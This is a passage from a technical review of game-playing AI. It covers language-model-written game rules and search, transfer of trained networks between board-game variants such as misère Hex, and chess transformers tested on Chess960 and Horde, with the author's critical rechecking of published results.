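A player forfeited if it failed to produce a legal move in time, and the arena didn't tell players which moves were legal. The backgammon and chess results therefore mostly show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble producing legal moves, and reveal little about its strategy. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search improved the quality of play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the Connect Four comparison on a smaller scale and got a similar result, 29 wins to 1. Model use for the whole study cost about $2.

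When a language model writes the code, the program could again end up with the wrong goal. If the code named the wrong winner at the end of a 50-move game, it would still get 49 of the 50 steps right, or 98%, but the search would look for moves that lose. The recorded games would reveal this error because they are all played to the end. But an error in a rule that random players rarely trigger could go undetected. In Yavalath, code that checked for three in a row before four would be wrong only when a player completed four in a row.

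The search did not always play as well with highly accurate code as with the true rules. In backgammon, the code was right on more than 99.9% of test steps, but the search using it lost 185 of 200 games to the same search using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two searches as playing similarly well, which fits their other games without hidden information much better than it fits backgammon.

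Card games were harder, because the search also has to guess the hidden cards. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the model used all 500 attempts and the code still got roughly a quarter of the test steps wrong. The search using this code beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which forfeited nearly every game, but the same search forfeited 94% of its games against a search with the true rules. In the invented card game Hand of War, the search lost to Gemini 2.5 Pro and even to random play.

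Lehrach and colleagues also trained networks inside the generated code, using a new network for each game and seat. Each network trained with PPO for 10 million steps against an opponent that moved at random. In tic-tac-toe, the network that moved second beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 87 of 100 games but lost all 100 to the tree search. This is probably because a random opponent seldom exploits a missed block, so training did little to teach the network to block reliably. The rules and payoffs were correct, but the network had learned to play against a particular kind of opponent, while the tree search had not.

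### Discovering a better general player

People designed UCT and its many successors by hand. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, propose changes to the search algorithm's code. Their system tested each new version and built on the better ones.

They divided a player into two parts. The general part decides which moves to simulate, how to record the results and which move to play, and it is the same for every game. The other part contains knowledge about one game, such as which moves look promising and who seems to be ahead. A poor search can look good if it comes with excellent knowledge, so the researchers scored the general part by how much it improved on a standard search with the same knowledge:

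Amp = (F_new − F_ref) / (U_max − F_ref)

F_new and F_ref are the average payoffs of the new search and the standard one, and U_max is the highest possible payoff. If the standard search averages 0.6 out of 1 and the new one 0.7, the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. The score puts games with different payoffs on a common scale.

The system developed its algorithms on 50 games, in five independent runs. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 19 other games, including Amazons, Hanabi and nine men's morris, and on 360 games built from Wikipedia articles. They kept articles with clear and complete rules and had a language model turn each into a working game. One was Achi, a Ghanaian game closely related to the sliding version of tic-tac-toe, with four pieces per player. Nearly half of the 360 games involve hidden information, and 61 of the rest involve chance.

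To check the translations, the researchers also generated 38 games for which they had reliable hand-written versions, and the two versions matched on legal moves, endings and payoffs. These games included chess and Go, whose code probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the check is less convincing for obscure games. But an error in the translation of Achi would matter little here, since every algorithm would be playing the same slightly different game.

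The discovered algorithms played against 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search, with 50 milliseconds per move. In each game, all the players had the same game-specific knowledge. The table shows how often the discovered algorithms ranked above UCT and above PUCT, the version AlphaZero uses. PUCT gives more simulations to moves that look promising in advance.

| Test games | Ranked above UCT | Ranked above PUCT |
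|---|---|---|
| 50 games used in development | 61.5% | 65.2% |
| 19 held-out games | 59.7% | 62.2% |
| 360 games from Wikipedia | 59.1% | 70.4% |
| 17 games with a trained network for each | 54.2% | 52.9% |

The algorithms' lead is modest, but it hardly shrinks on new games, and against PUCT it is largest on the Wikipedia games. The algorithms had therefore not simply adapted to the 50 games used in development. When the algorithms and PUCT both use trained networks, the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

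Some of the discovered changes are easy to understand. The most consistent algorithm multiplies the bonus for less-tried moves by 1 + 0.05 ln(number of legal moves), which is 1.11 with nine moves and 1.29 with 361, the number of points on a Go board. The bonus is also 25% larger in games with hidden information. When the researchers removed such changes one at a time, the effects in games without trained networks were mixed, so no single change explains the improvement.

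Li and colleagues also tested their general players against programs built for particular games. The general players lost almost every game when the programs were set to medium or high difficulty. At the easiest settings, they scored 32–41% in Othello, but at most 10% in Go on a 9×9 board and 7% in chess. The researchers conclude that better search helps a player use the knowledge it has, but can't make up for missing knowledge.

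### Do stated rules make the test too easy?

In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue that general game playing is no longer a useful test of general intelligence. They object mainly that the agent nearly always has a perfect model of the game, which solves a large part of the problem for it. They regard the resulting agents as adapted to one game after another rather than adaptable, because the rules never change unexpectedly.

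The term "Knightian uncertainty" comes from economics, where it describes situations in which people have no basis for calculating probabilities. Dice don't create this kind of uncertainty, since players know the odds. In a game of Knightian uncertainty, the available actions, their effects, the rewards and the observations can all change abruptly at any point. For example, a rook could start to move like a bishop or a king in the middle of a chess game.

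They propose testing an agent trained on chess first on close variants, with shuffled pieces or different boards, and then on less similar games, poker or backgammon. The agent would see perhaps five to ten demonstration games but not the rules, and they say search would be impossible without the rules.

Success in the competition is no evidence that an agent can notice or work out a rule change. The change to the rook is difficult for CadiaPlayer only because it is hidden. If the program received a new rules file when the rook changed, it could start a new search from the current position. Without the file, it would keep simulating the old rook.

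Stating the rules makes the task easier because the agent doesn't have to discover what changed, but it also means that an agent that knows the rules and still plays badly can't have failed because it missed the change. In the gin rummy results, the search with the true rules played legally while the search with the generated code kept forfeiting, so the fault was in the code.

In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson proposed harder versions of the competition. In one, players would see examples of play and have to infer the rules. In another, they would have only sensors, possible actions and a meter showing how well they were doing. Neither would replace the original test, because an agent that inferred the rules would still have to use them to play well. The losses to specialist programs show that this is still difficult.

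The claim that withholding the rules makes search impossible now looks too strong, since an agent could write its own model of the game from the demonstrations and use that model to search. Lehrach and colleagues used five recorded games, about as many as the proposed test would allow. But their system also had the written rules, so its results don't show that demonstrations alone would be enough.

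## Does a network trained on one board game transfer to another?

A general game player starts each new game without habits or experience from earlier games. A policy-value network stores both in its weights, which an experimenter can copy into a network for another game. AlphaZero used a separate network for each of its three games, so its success did not test transfer between games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

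### Early transfer of values

Researchers tried to carry experience between games in the first years of the general game playing competition. In *Value Function Transfer for General Game Playing*, Banerjee, Kuhlmann and Stone used a learner that estimates Q(s, a), the expected payoff of move a in position s. Such a learner normally starts with the same default estimate for every move and corrects its estimates by playing, but they wanted it to start with better ones.

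They defined four patterns that can occur in any two-player game where players alternate moves and nothing is hidden:

- a move that wins at once
- a move that stops the opponent from winning next turn
- a move that fails to stop it
- a move that creates a fork, meaning two threats at the same time

The program finds the patterns by looking a few moves ahead. After training on tic-tac-toe, it averages Q over the moves that matched each pattern. In a new game, any move that matches a pattern starts with that pattern's average, or with the highest average if it matches several.

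Banerjee and colleagues tested the learner on 4×4 versions of Connect-3, where players drop pieces into columns and try to line up three, and CaptureGo, a simple relative of Go. The learner scored well from the start in both games, and in Connect-3 it reached optimal play after fewer games than a learner without transfer. The opponent was weak because it looked only one full turn ahead and otherwise moved at random, and they note that their patterns looked further ahead than that.

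These patterns would still work under misère rules. "A move that wins at once" refers to the payoffs in the current rules file, so completing a row in misère tic-tac-toe would no longer match it. But people had to write the patterns by hand. Kuhlmann and Stone, in *Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games*, represented rules as graphs so that a program could recognize games it had encountered before, or similar ones. Jung and Hoey, in *Distance-Based Mapping for General Game Playing*, later estimated distances between such graphs, but they still describe the difficulty of finding similar features in two games' rules as a major barrier to transfer.

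### Fitting one network to many boards

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues transferred complete AlphaZero-style networks between games in Ludii. A journal version, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, appeared in 2023.

The first obstacle is board size. The last layers of an ordinary AlphaZero network are fully connected, with a separate weight for every combination of input and output, so their weights from one board size don't fit another. A layer that links each cell of a 9×9 board to each possible placement needs 81 × 81 = 6,561 weights, and on a 19×19 board it needs 361 × 361 = 130,321.

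A convolutional layer avoids this by applying a small filter, here a 3×3 grid of weights, at every cell of the board. A larger board only means applying the filter more often. If every layer up to the move suggestions works like this, the network is fully convolutional and accepts any board size. The estimate of who will win has to be a single number, so the network first pools each of its internal feature maps over the whole board. The Gomoku network had 180,472 weights on all four board sizes from 9×9 to 19×19. Fully convolutional networks with pooling were also among the strongest designs in ordinary play in most of the games where Soemers and colleagues compared them.

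The second obstacle is that games describe their positions differently. The network's input is a stack of grids called channels, each holding one kind of information about every cell. Gomoku has nine:

- two mark the players' stones
- two show whose turn it is
- four mark where the last two moves started and ended
- one shows which cells belong to the board

Hex has a tenth, which shows whether the players have swapped sides. Games with several kinds of piece have a channel for each.

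To transfer a network, the program must match the channels that mean the same thing in both games. Most matches are obvious. Pieces are matched by identical names or, if there are none, by the edit distance between the ludemes that define them. Minishogi, a 5×5 version of shogi, has ten piece types and full shogi has fourteen, so in a transfer from minishogi to shogi the extra types must reuse the weights of a similar piece. This method relies partly on consistent piece names in Ludii, a clue that the Stanford competition removed by scrambling names.

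Let Θ(k, i) be the 3×3 grid of weights that connects input channel i to feature k in the network's first layer. If channel i in the source game matches channel j in the target game, the program sets

Θ_target(k, j) = Θ_source(k, i) for every feature k.

In a zero-shot test, weights for an unmatched channel start at zero, so the information in that channel doesn't affect the network's output. The program copies the middle layers unchanged. If the two games were the same game with its channels shuffled, the new network would play exactly like the old one. Soemers and colleagues define a correct transfer this way because "correct" is hard to define once the rules differ.

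The outputs need matching as well. In games where players only place pieces, the network has one main output per cell. In games where pieces move, it has 49 per cell, one for each combination of seven horizontal and seven vertical distances. Distances beyond two steps are grouped together. To transfer from a placing game to a moving game, the program copies each cell's single output 49 times. In transfers from a moving game to a placing game, almost nothing about moves carries over.

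### Results in Ludii

Soemers and colleagues took nine games with two to six variants each and trained a separate network on every variant for 20 hours, using 8 graphics processors. They then moved each network to every other variant of its game, for a total of 150 transfers, and did the same for several groups of different games. In each zero-shot test, the transferred network played 300 games against the network trained on the target. Both used a tree search with 800 iterations per move. Finally, they fine-tuned the transferred network for 20 hours and repeated the match.

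| Trained on | Tested on | Kind of change | Zero-shot wins | Wins after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex 9×9 | Hex 19×19 | Level | 100% | 100% |
| Hex 19×19 | Hex 9×9 | Level | 0% | 48% |
| Gomoku 9×9 | Gomoku 19×19 | Level | 19% | 78% |
| Gomoku 19×19 | Gomoku 9×9 | Level | 20% | 56% |
| Breakthrough, square board | Breakthrough, hexagonal board | Level and rule | 1% | 55% |
| Broken Line, five wins | Broken Line, six wins | Objective | 50% | 50% |
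| Minishogi | Shogi | Level and rule | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | Level and rule | 0% | 36% |
| Diagonal Hex 13×13 | Hex 13×13 | Objective | 0% | 0% |
| Hex 11×11 | Misère Hex 11×11 | Objective | 0% | 98% |
| Misère Hex 11×11 | Hex 11×11 | Objective | 0% | 45% |

In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Breakthrough is a race to the far side, and the two boards in the table have sides of eight cells. In Broken Line, only diagonal lines count.

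The fine-tuned networks had an advantage because they had trained for 40 hours in total, while their opponents had trained for 20. A score above 50% therefore shows that an old network is a useful starting point if you already have one, but not that training on another game first is better than spending all 40 hours on the target game.

The two results near 50% in Broken Line (the reverse transfer scored 47%) may mostly reflect draws rather than a network adapting to a new line length. A draw must count as half a win, because 47.17% of 300 games is 141.5, so a player who blocks well enough to draw every game would score 50% without ever making a line of six. The network did need some skill to do this, since one trained on lines of three on a hexagonal board scored 0% in the same match. But practice at making and blocking lines of five also helps in a game about lines of six, so an agent could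 do well here without responding to the new objective.

### Board size or training time?

Differences in training could explain why Hex networks seem to transfer perfectly from small boards to large ones and not at all the other way. Every network trained for 20 hours, but small-board networks completed more training epochs in that time because, on a large board, each pass through the network takes longer, the game logic runs more slowly and games last for more moves. In transfers in either direction, the network trained on the smaller board therefore had at least as much training as its opponent.

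Other results suggest that some of the large-board specialists were weak. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, scored 0% on ordinary Hex boards up to 13×13 but between 9% and 28% against the 19×19 specialist. The shogi specialist also looks weak, since a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has only one kind of piece per player, won 53% of its games against it with no training on shogi. Minishogi's 97% is therefore less impressive, because part of it must come from playing an opponent that had learned little in its 20 hours.

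*AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) replaces AlphaZero's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer also accepts boards of different sizes. Fujita trained every network for 1,000 iterations, whatever its board size, and rated all players, including random players and tree searches without a network, on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. To make the boards comparable, the table rescales Fujita's ratings so that random play on a board is 0% and AlphaZero trained on that board is 100%.

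| Game | Small-board network on large board | Search without a network, large board | Large-board network on small board | Search without a network, small board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 (5×4 and 7×6) | 33% | 56% | 65% | 72% |
| Gomoku (6×6 and 9×9) | 64% | 35% | 83% | 87% |
| Othello (6×6 and 8×8) | 58% | 49% | 81% | 61% |

In Fujita's experiments, networks transferred better from large boards to small ones in all three games. The design has the opposite bias, because each iteration uses a fixed number of games and a game on a large board supplies more positions to learn from. So the direction in Hex was partly due to the training schedule, and we can't conclude that either direction is better in general. A fair test would match the networks by strength on their own boards before transferring them.

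The search without a network is also a good check on whether the earlier training helped. It used 400 simulations per move and beat the transferred network in three of the six cases. In Connect 4, a program would have done better on the new board without the network.

### When old training does lasting harm

Negative transfer occurs when training on one game first makes a network worse at another. In the clearest case in Ludii, a network trained on 13×13 Diagonal Hex still lost all 300 games of ordinary 13×13 Hex, after 20 hours of fine-tuning on that game, to a network that had started from random weights.

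In Diagonal Hex, two stones connect if a single cell edge runs from a corner of one to a corner of the other. In ordinary Hex, two such stones are not yet connected, but either of the two cells between them would connect them, so if the opponent takes one, the player can take the other. A network trained on Diagonal Hex has learned to treat the pair as already connected, so nothing in its training would lead it to take the second cell. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may differ too much for the network to transfer well. They also suggest that because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex, the network's old estimates of who will win may be badly wrong.

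One likely reason fine-tuning doesn't repair this is that the network produces its own training games. If its move suggestions are poor, the search concentrates on poor moves, and the network then learns from the resulting games. Soemers and colleagues tried to prevent this by resetting the last layers before fine-tuning, so that the first games would be more random, but this made little difference overall.

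Some of the harm may be due to chance. Soemers and colleagues reran the Diagonal Hex transfers with equal network sizes, but these networks were already the same size, so the second run was in effect a repeat. The transfer from 11×11 Diagonal Hex to 11×11 Hex scored 6% in the first run and 42% in the second. The transfers from 13×13 and 19×19 Diagonal Hex to 13×13 Hex scored 0% both times. Those two failures look real, but other individual percentages in the tables could easily have come out very differently.

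### Misère Hex

In misère Hex, a player who connects their own two sides loses. Networks trained on ordinary Hex, at all five board sizes, scored 0% at misère Hex against the network trained on it. That network also scored 0% on all five ordinary boards.

The two games have the same board, legal moves and channels, so the program could copy every weight to its exact counterpart. This made the transfer perfect by the definition of correct transfer above. But none of the ten input channels contains the winning condition, so the network gives the same move suggestions and the same estimate of who will win for a given position in both games. Irpan and Song's objection to hidden changes therefore applies in full.

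It applies only partly to the agent as a whole, because the tree search runs on the new rules. An AlphaZero-style search picks the move with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P is the network's suggestion for the move, and the other symbols mean the same as in CadiaPlayer's formula. A simulation that reaches the end of the game returns the true payoff under the misère rules, but one that stops earlier returns the network's estimate, which still scores a nearly finished chain as nearly a win.

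Suppose 100 simulations pass through a move that extends the player's own chain. Five reach the end of the game, where the player has connected and scores −1, and the other 95 stop at positions that the network rates at 0.8. The average is (95 × 0.8 − 5) / 100 = 0.71, so the move looks excellent even though every finished game was a loss. At the start of an 11×11 game, the search can't reach a finished game unless it looks at least 21 moves ahead, since each player needs 11 stones to cross the board. By the time results from finished games dominate the average, the player may be unable to avoid completing the chain.

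Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) studied this problem in mazes, where it is easier to see, in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*. They trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with a gap at one end, and then moved the gaps to the opposite ends. The search used the correct new map, but the network's estimates still favoured the old gaps. A simulated step into the wall leaves the agent where it was and reduces the expected reward by only 5%, so the estimate halves only after about 14 wasted steps. Ordinary AlphaZero did badly in these mazes even with a relatively large planning budget.

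Their solution makes the search follow its best estimate more greedily, keep its tree from one move to the next, and drop any path that returns to a position already visited. With all three changes, the agent solved every version of the maze, but without the last one it scored close to zero. The last change can't help in Hex, because stones never move and so no position repeats.

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) also found that more search is not always enough. The board contains a brick, which is moved to a new position for testing. Plain tree search and exhaustive search performed better than AlphaZero, and more search iterations did not fix AlphaZero's play for some brick positions. Training with the brick in more places helped.

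### Does a score of 0% show that the network kept the old goal?

The Hex network's loss of all 300 misère games does not prove that it was still playing to connect its sides. It did connect them in every game, because Hex has no draws and the player who connects loses in misère Hex. But a misère specialist wins by forcing its opponent to connect, so a player that picked moves at random might also have connected in all 300 games.

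The same study contains many scores of 0% even where the goal stayed the same. The 19×19 Hex network scored 0% on the 9×9 board under identical rules. In Breakthrough, a network from an 8×8 square board scored 0% on a hexagonal board with sides of six, where the aim is still to reach the far side. These networks probably just played badly. As in CoinRun, a low score alone doesn't show whether a network played badly or pursued the wrong goal.

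Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024), in a summary of the journal version, suggest that any zero-shot score substantially above 0% could count as some degree of success. This assumes that a player with no useful knowledge would score about 0%. The assumption seems safe against a strong specialist, but less so against the 19×19 Hex network, which lost games even to networks trained on Diagonal Hex. It could easily be checked by playing each specialist against a random player.

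For misère Hex, a random player would be even more useful as the opponent. Suppose the Hex network picks its own moves, without any search:

| What carried over from Hex | Likely result against a random player in misère Hex |
|---|---|
| The skill and the old goal | Loses nearly every game, because it connects quickly and nobody stops it |
| Neither the skill nor the goal | Wins about half |
| Habits that happen to suit misère Hex | Wins clearly more than half |

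A score far below 50% would be strong evidence that the network is still playing competently toward the old goal, since a player has to be good at connecting to lose that reliably. The experimenter could then add the search and measure how much the true payoffs correct the network's play.

Two more controls would help locate the fault. The first runs the same search with an untrained network. If the Hex network does worse than the untrained one, its training is harming the search. The second keeps the network's move suggestions but replaces its estimate of who will win with the results of random simulated games. If play improves a lot, the old objective was affecting play mainly through that estimate.

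The scores after fine-tuning show that the 11×11 Hex network had learned something useful for misère Hex, despite its initial 0%. After 20 hours of misère training, it won 98% of its games against the misère specialist, and 93% when the researchers reset its last layers first. A network that has learned which stones connect can presumably use this to avoid connecting them. The extra training time may explain part of the gain, which could be checked by comparing against a misère network trained for 40 hours. It can't explain all of the gain, because the misère network also had 40 hours of training in total after fine-tuning on ordinary Hex, and it won only 45% there. The 19×19 Hex network won only 3% at misère Hex after the same fine-tuning.

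### Networks that receive more information about the game

One way to avoid this problem is to include the rules in the network's input. Fujita's multi-game networks receive a marker that identifies the game as Connect 4, Gomoku or Othello. On the full-size boards, the strongest of them came within about 165 Elo points of separate AlphaZero networks in all three games. The marker only selects among games from training, though, so the network couldn't use a new marker for a misère version. Training on three games didn't help this network adapt to a different board size either. On the 6×6 Othello board it reached only 19% on the rescaled measure, while the network trained on 8×8 Othello alone reached 81%.

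*Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2024) puts part of the rules into the network's input. The network, AlphaGateau, receives a chess position as a graph, with squares as points and possible moves as arrows between them. Each arrow has 15 numbers that encode, for example, whether the move is currently legal and whether a knight could make it. The same weights work on a 5×5 board, which has 455 arrows, and on a full board, which has 1,858.

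After training only on 5×5 chess, AlphaGateau reached an Elo rating of 807 on the full board. A small AlphaZero-style network trained on the full board for 500 iterations reached 667, although Rigaux and Kashima put little effort into tuning it. They trained each network once, and the ratings compare only the players in their experiment. Fine-tuning raised AlphaGateau's rating to 1,876. A smaller version that started from scratch did about as well after a similar amount of training on the full board, so the head start didn't clearly lead to stronger play in the end.

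Rigaux and Kashima published one game played by the network trained only on 5×5 chess. The network seemed to undervalue a knight, probably because a knight is worth less on a 5×5 board, where it has little room to move. The arrows show where a knight can go on the new board, but the network's estimate of the piece's value came from 5×5 games.

The arrows would reflect a change in how the knight moves but not a change of objective, because ordinary chess and a version in which checkmate loses have the same squares and legal moves. AlphaGateau would give the same estimates for both games, as the Hex network did.

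## What do chess variants show about trained chess models?

Researchers can use strong chess programs to measure how much good play changes when the rules change, and so how much a model trained on ordinary chess would have to adapt.

### How altered rules change good play

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues made nine small changes to chess and trained an AlphaZero network from scratch for each. Eight are rule shifts, such as forbidding castling, letting pawns move sideways, or letting players capture their own pieces. The ninth is an objective shift that makes stalemate a win for the player who forces it instead of a draw. In stalemate, the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

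Each network played 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. In every variant, draws became more common with more thinking time. The variants with the fewest draws were Torpedo chess (pawns can move two squares at any time), a milder version of it, chess without castling, and chess where stalemate counts as a win. The stalemate rule made little difference. According to the study's published version, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), it led to 2.4% fewer draws than classical chess at one second per move and only 0.8% fewer at one minute.

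The relative worth of the pieces changed much more. Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the one-second games, which predicts the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) from piece counts alone:

result ≈ tanh(w₀ + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q)

Here d_N is the player's number of knights minus the opponent's, and the other differences are defined the same way. The tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1. Dividing a piece's weight by w_P gives its value in pawns.

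| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | White's score at one minute per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 50.8% |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 51.3% |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 51.1% |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 54.0% |
| Pawns can move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 50.5% |

A player who gives up a knight for two pawns loses the value of about one pawn in classical chess, but gains 0.2 pawns when pawns can move sideways. AlphaZero often made this trade in the sideways variant. A network that kept its classical piece values would avoid the trade and misvalue many others.

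The networks' preferred openings also give a measure of how much two games differ in competent play, rather than in the wording of their rules. Tomašev and colleagues drew opening sequences from the classical network's move suggestions and calculated how likely each variant's network was to suggest them. The average of log(p/q), where p is the classical probability and q the variant's, was 2.59 for winning stalemates and 24.23 for sideways pawns. A typical classical opening was therefore about 13 times less likely under the stalemate network and tens of billions of times less likely under the sideways network. The measure probably understates the stalemate change because that change matters mainly in endgames.

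All these comparisons assume that the ten networks play about equally well. The researchers had no outside opponents to test this against, but former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied the games and found the play convincing enough to describe a style for each variant.

Some rule changes reverse whether a strategy helps or hurts. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan (2026) ran tournaments between simple chess programs that judge positions by different combinations of features, such as material or king safety. They measured each feature's importance with the Banzhaf power index, which is the average difference a feature makes when added to combinations of the others. Across seven variants, 6 of the 11 features helped under some rules and hurt under others. The most important feature differed in five of the seven variants. EngineLab's code repository lists standard chess among the seven, along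 with Chess960, Horde and antichess, in which a player wins by losing every piece.

Gu and Yuan also started a learner on one variant with what it had learned on another. This helped between similar variants but reliably hurt when the earlier variant had an inverted objective. The 11×11 Hex network transferred much better when fine-tuned on misère Hex. Perhaps it could reuse its skill with connections, whereas EngineLab's learner carried over only its preferences among features, which were wrong for the new variant.

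### Transformers that learned from Stockfish

AlphaZero's networks were trained from scratch for each variant, so their results don't show how well a network trained on standard chess can play a variant. An early test of that used Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row. This is almost a pure level shift, because the rules and objective stay the same apart from an adjustment to castling.

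In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a very strong search program, on positions from 10 million human games. The transformers did no search. The smallest, with 9 million weights, reached a rating of 2054 at standard blitz (fast chess) on the website Lichess, but only 1539 at Chess960. The researchers concluded that the change from standard chess was too great for their models. Illegal moves can't explain the drop, because the software restricted the model to legal ones.

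Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár examined a similar model much more closely in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). Their transformer had about 270 million weights. It received one position as text, with no record of earlier moves, and gave a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. It then played the most probable one, even if it was illegal. The model trained on about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move, so it learned by imitation and never received a reward for winning a game.

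The researchers removed about 2.5 million positions from the training data to make them out-of-distribution. These positions had more pieces of one type than normal, such as three white queens, or two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. They arise through promotion, when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The model could still learn about promotion from other positions, but it never trained on a board with such a surplus.

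Mészáros and colleagues distinguish rule extrapolation, which is continuing to make legal moves in unfamiliar situations, from strategy adaptation, which is finding good moves when the strategies learned in training no longer fit. They measured strategy adaptation by comparing the model's move with the moves chosen by a deep Stockfish search.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
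|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles with surplus pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with surplus pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Any shuffled back row | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% |
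| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

### How much do the legal moves prove?

The strongest results are on the puzzles. A puzzle has only one good move at each step, so a mismatch with Stockfish nearly always means a mistake. With surplus pieces on the board, the model found the first move almost as often as in ordinary puzzles. It solved 54.7% of these puzzles completely, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. All four of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king to capture. But 342 puzzles had a pinned piece, so the model usually got pins right.

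The model's low agreement with Stockfish in game positions with surplus pieces is harder to interpret. A player with three queens often has many winning moves, and the model may have chosen a different one from Stockfish. The same problem affects the boards full of knights, where White is overwhelmingly ahead. An experimenter could test whether the model's moves still win by having it play the positions to the end and counting its wins.

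The figure for Chess960 starting positions is easy to reach, even though at most 20 of the 1,968 possible moves are legal there. The pawns start in their usual places, so all 16 of their ordinary first moves are legal in every one of these positions. A program that always moved a pawn two squares forward, from d2 to d4, would score 100%.

Mészáros and colleagues' counts show that the model played either d2–d4 or c2–c4 in 695 of the 959 positions, or 72%. Stockfish chose one of these two moves in 28%, and its choices varied much more with where the pieces stood. The model made 851 pawn moves and 74 knight moves. These add up to 925, the number of legal moves implied by its score, so the other 34 must have been illegal. If those were all attempts to move pieces other than pawns, nearly a third of its attempts to move such pieces broke the rules. Perhaps the model sometimes tried to move a knight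 from its usual starting square when no knight was there.

Complete games give better evidence that the model can follow the rules of Chess960. In a tournament, 99.36% of its Chess960 moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in standard chess. Illegal moves were eight times as frequent in Chess960, but the model was clearly not just relying on a few safe pawn moves.

### Why Chess960 looked easy on Lichess

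Mészáros and colleagues tested the model's playing strength by letting it play people and other programs on Lichess and by running tournaments against the five weakest of Stockfish's 21 skill levels. Each player in a tournament played 500 games. For Horde, a variant with an army of pawns, they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
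|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Average rating of its opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Share of games against people | 14% | 57% | 76% |
| Place in the tournament | 3rd of 6 | 5th of 6 | 6th of 6 |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |

On Lichess, the model seems to play Chess960 as well as standard chess. In the tournaments, however, its rating fell from about 105 points above the average of the Stockfish levels in standard chess to about 132 below it in Chess960, a drop of nearly 240 points.

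Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the opponents. People also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so they play worse too when the back row is shuffled. Ratings only compare players with one another, so they barely change if everyone gets worse by a similar amount. Stockfish is a more consistent standard for comparison because it searches for the best move in the same way in both games.

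The Lichess ratings are also unreliable for other reasons. The model played mostly programs in standard chess and mostly people in Chess960. It scored 30% in its Chess960 games, counting a draw as half a win, although a player rated 1571 should score only about 6% against opponents rated 2041. Its opponents must have varied enormously in strength, and 100 games against such a mixture don't determine a rating precisely. Draws by repetition may also have lowered its standard rating. The model doesn't receive earlier positions, so it can't detect when a third repetition is about to produce a draw, and 41% of its standard games on Lichess were drawn.

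In the tournament's Chess960 games, Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for each side before the contestants took over. The model still did worse in the positions that followed from a shuffled start, even though a very strong player had already developed the pieces, so unfamiliar openings alone don't explain the drop.

### Horde and the new objective

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black, with no king to checkmate, wins by capturing every white piece. Horde is an extreme level shift for both sides, and for Black it is also an objective shift.

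The model won 31 of its 250 tournament games as White. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 76 of 250 as Black, but 76 seems to be its total for both colours. Their results table shows 205 losses as Black and no draws, which leaves 45 wins. Adding the 31 wins as White gives 76 wins in 500 games, which matches the model's overall score of 15%.

They also remark that the model plays better as Black with a new goal than as White with the usual one. This is still true with the corrected number, at 18% as Black against 12% as White. But Black seems to have the easier game, since it won 61% of the time when the Fairy-Stockfish levels played one another. The model's better results as Black may therefore have nothing to do with the goal.

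The model's input did not include the rule that Black had to capture all of White's pieces. It did show that the white king was missing, so one policy could in principle play both this variant and standard chess well, which is impossible for Hex and misère Hex because their positions look identical. But the model had never trained on a board without a white king, and its weights stayed fixed during the tournament, so it had no way to learn what the missing king meant.

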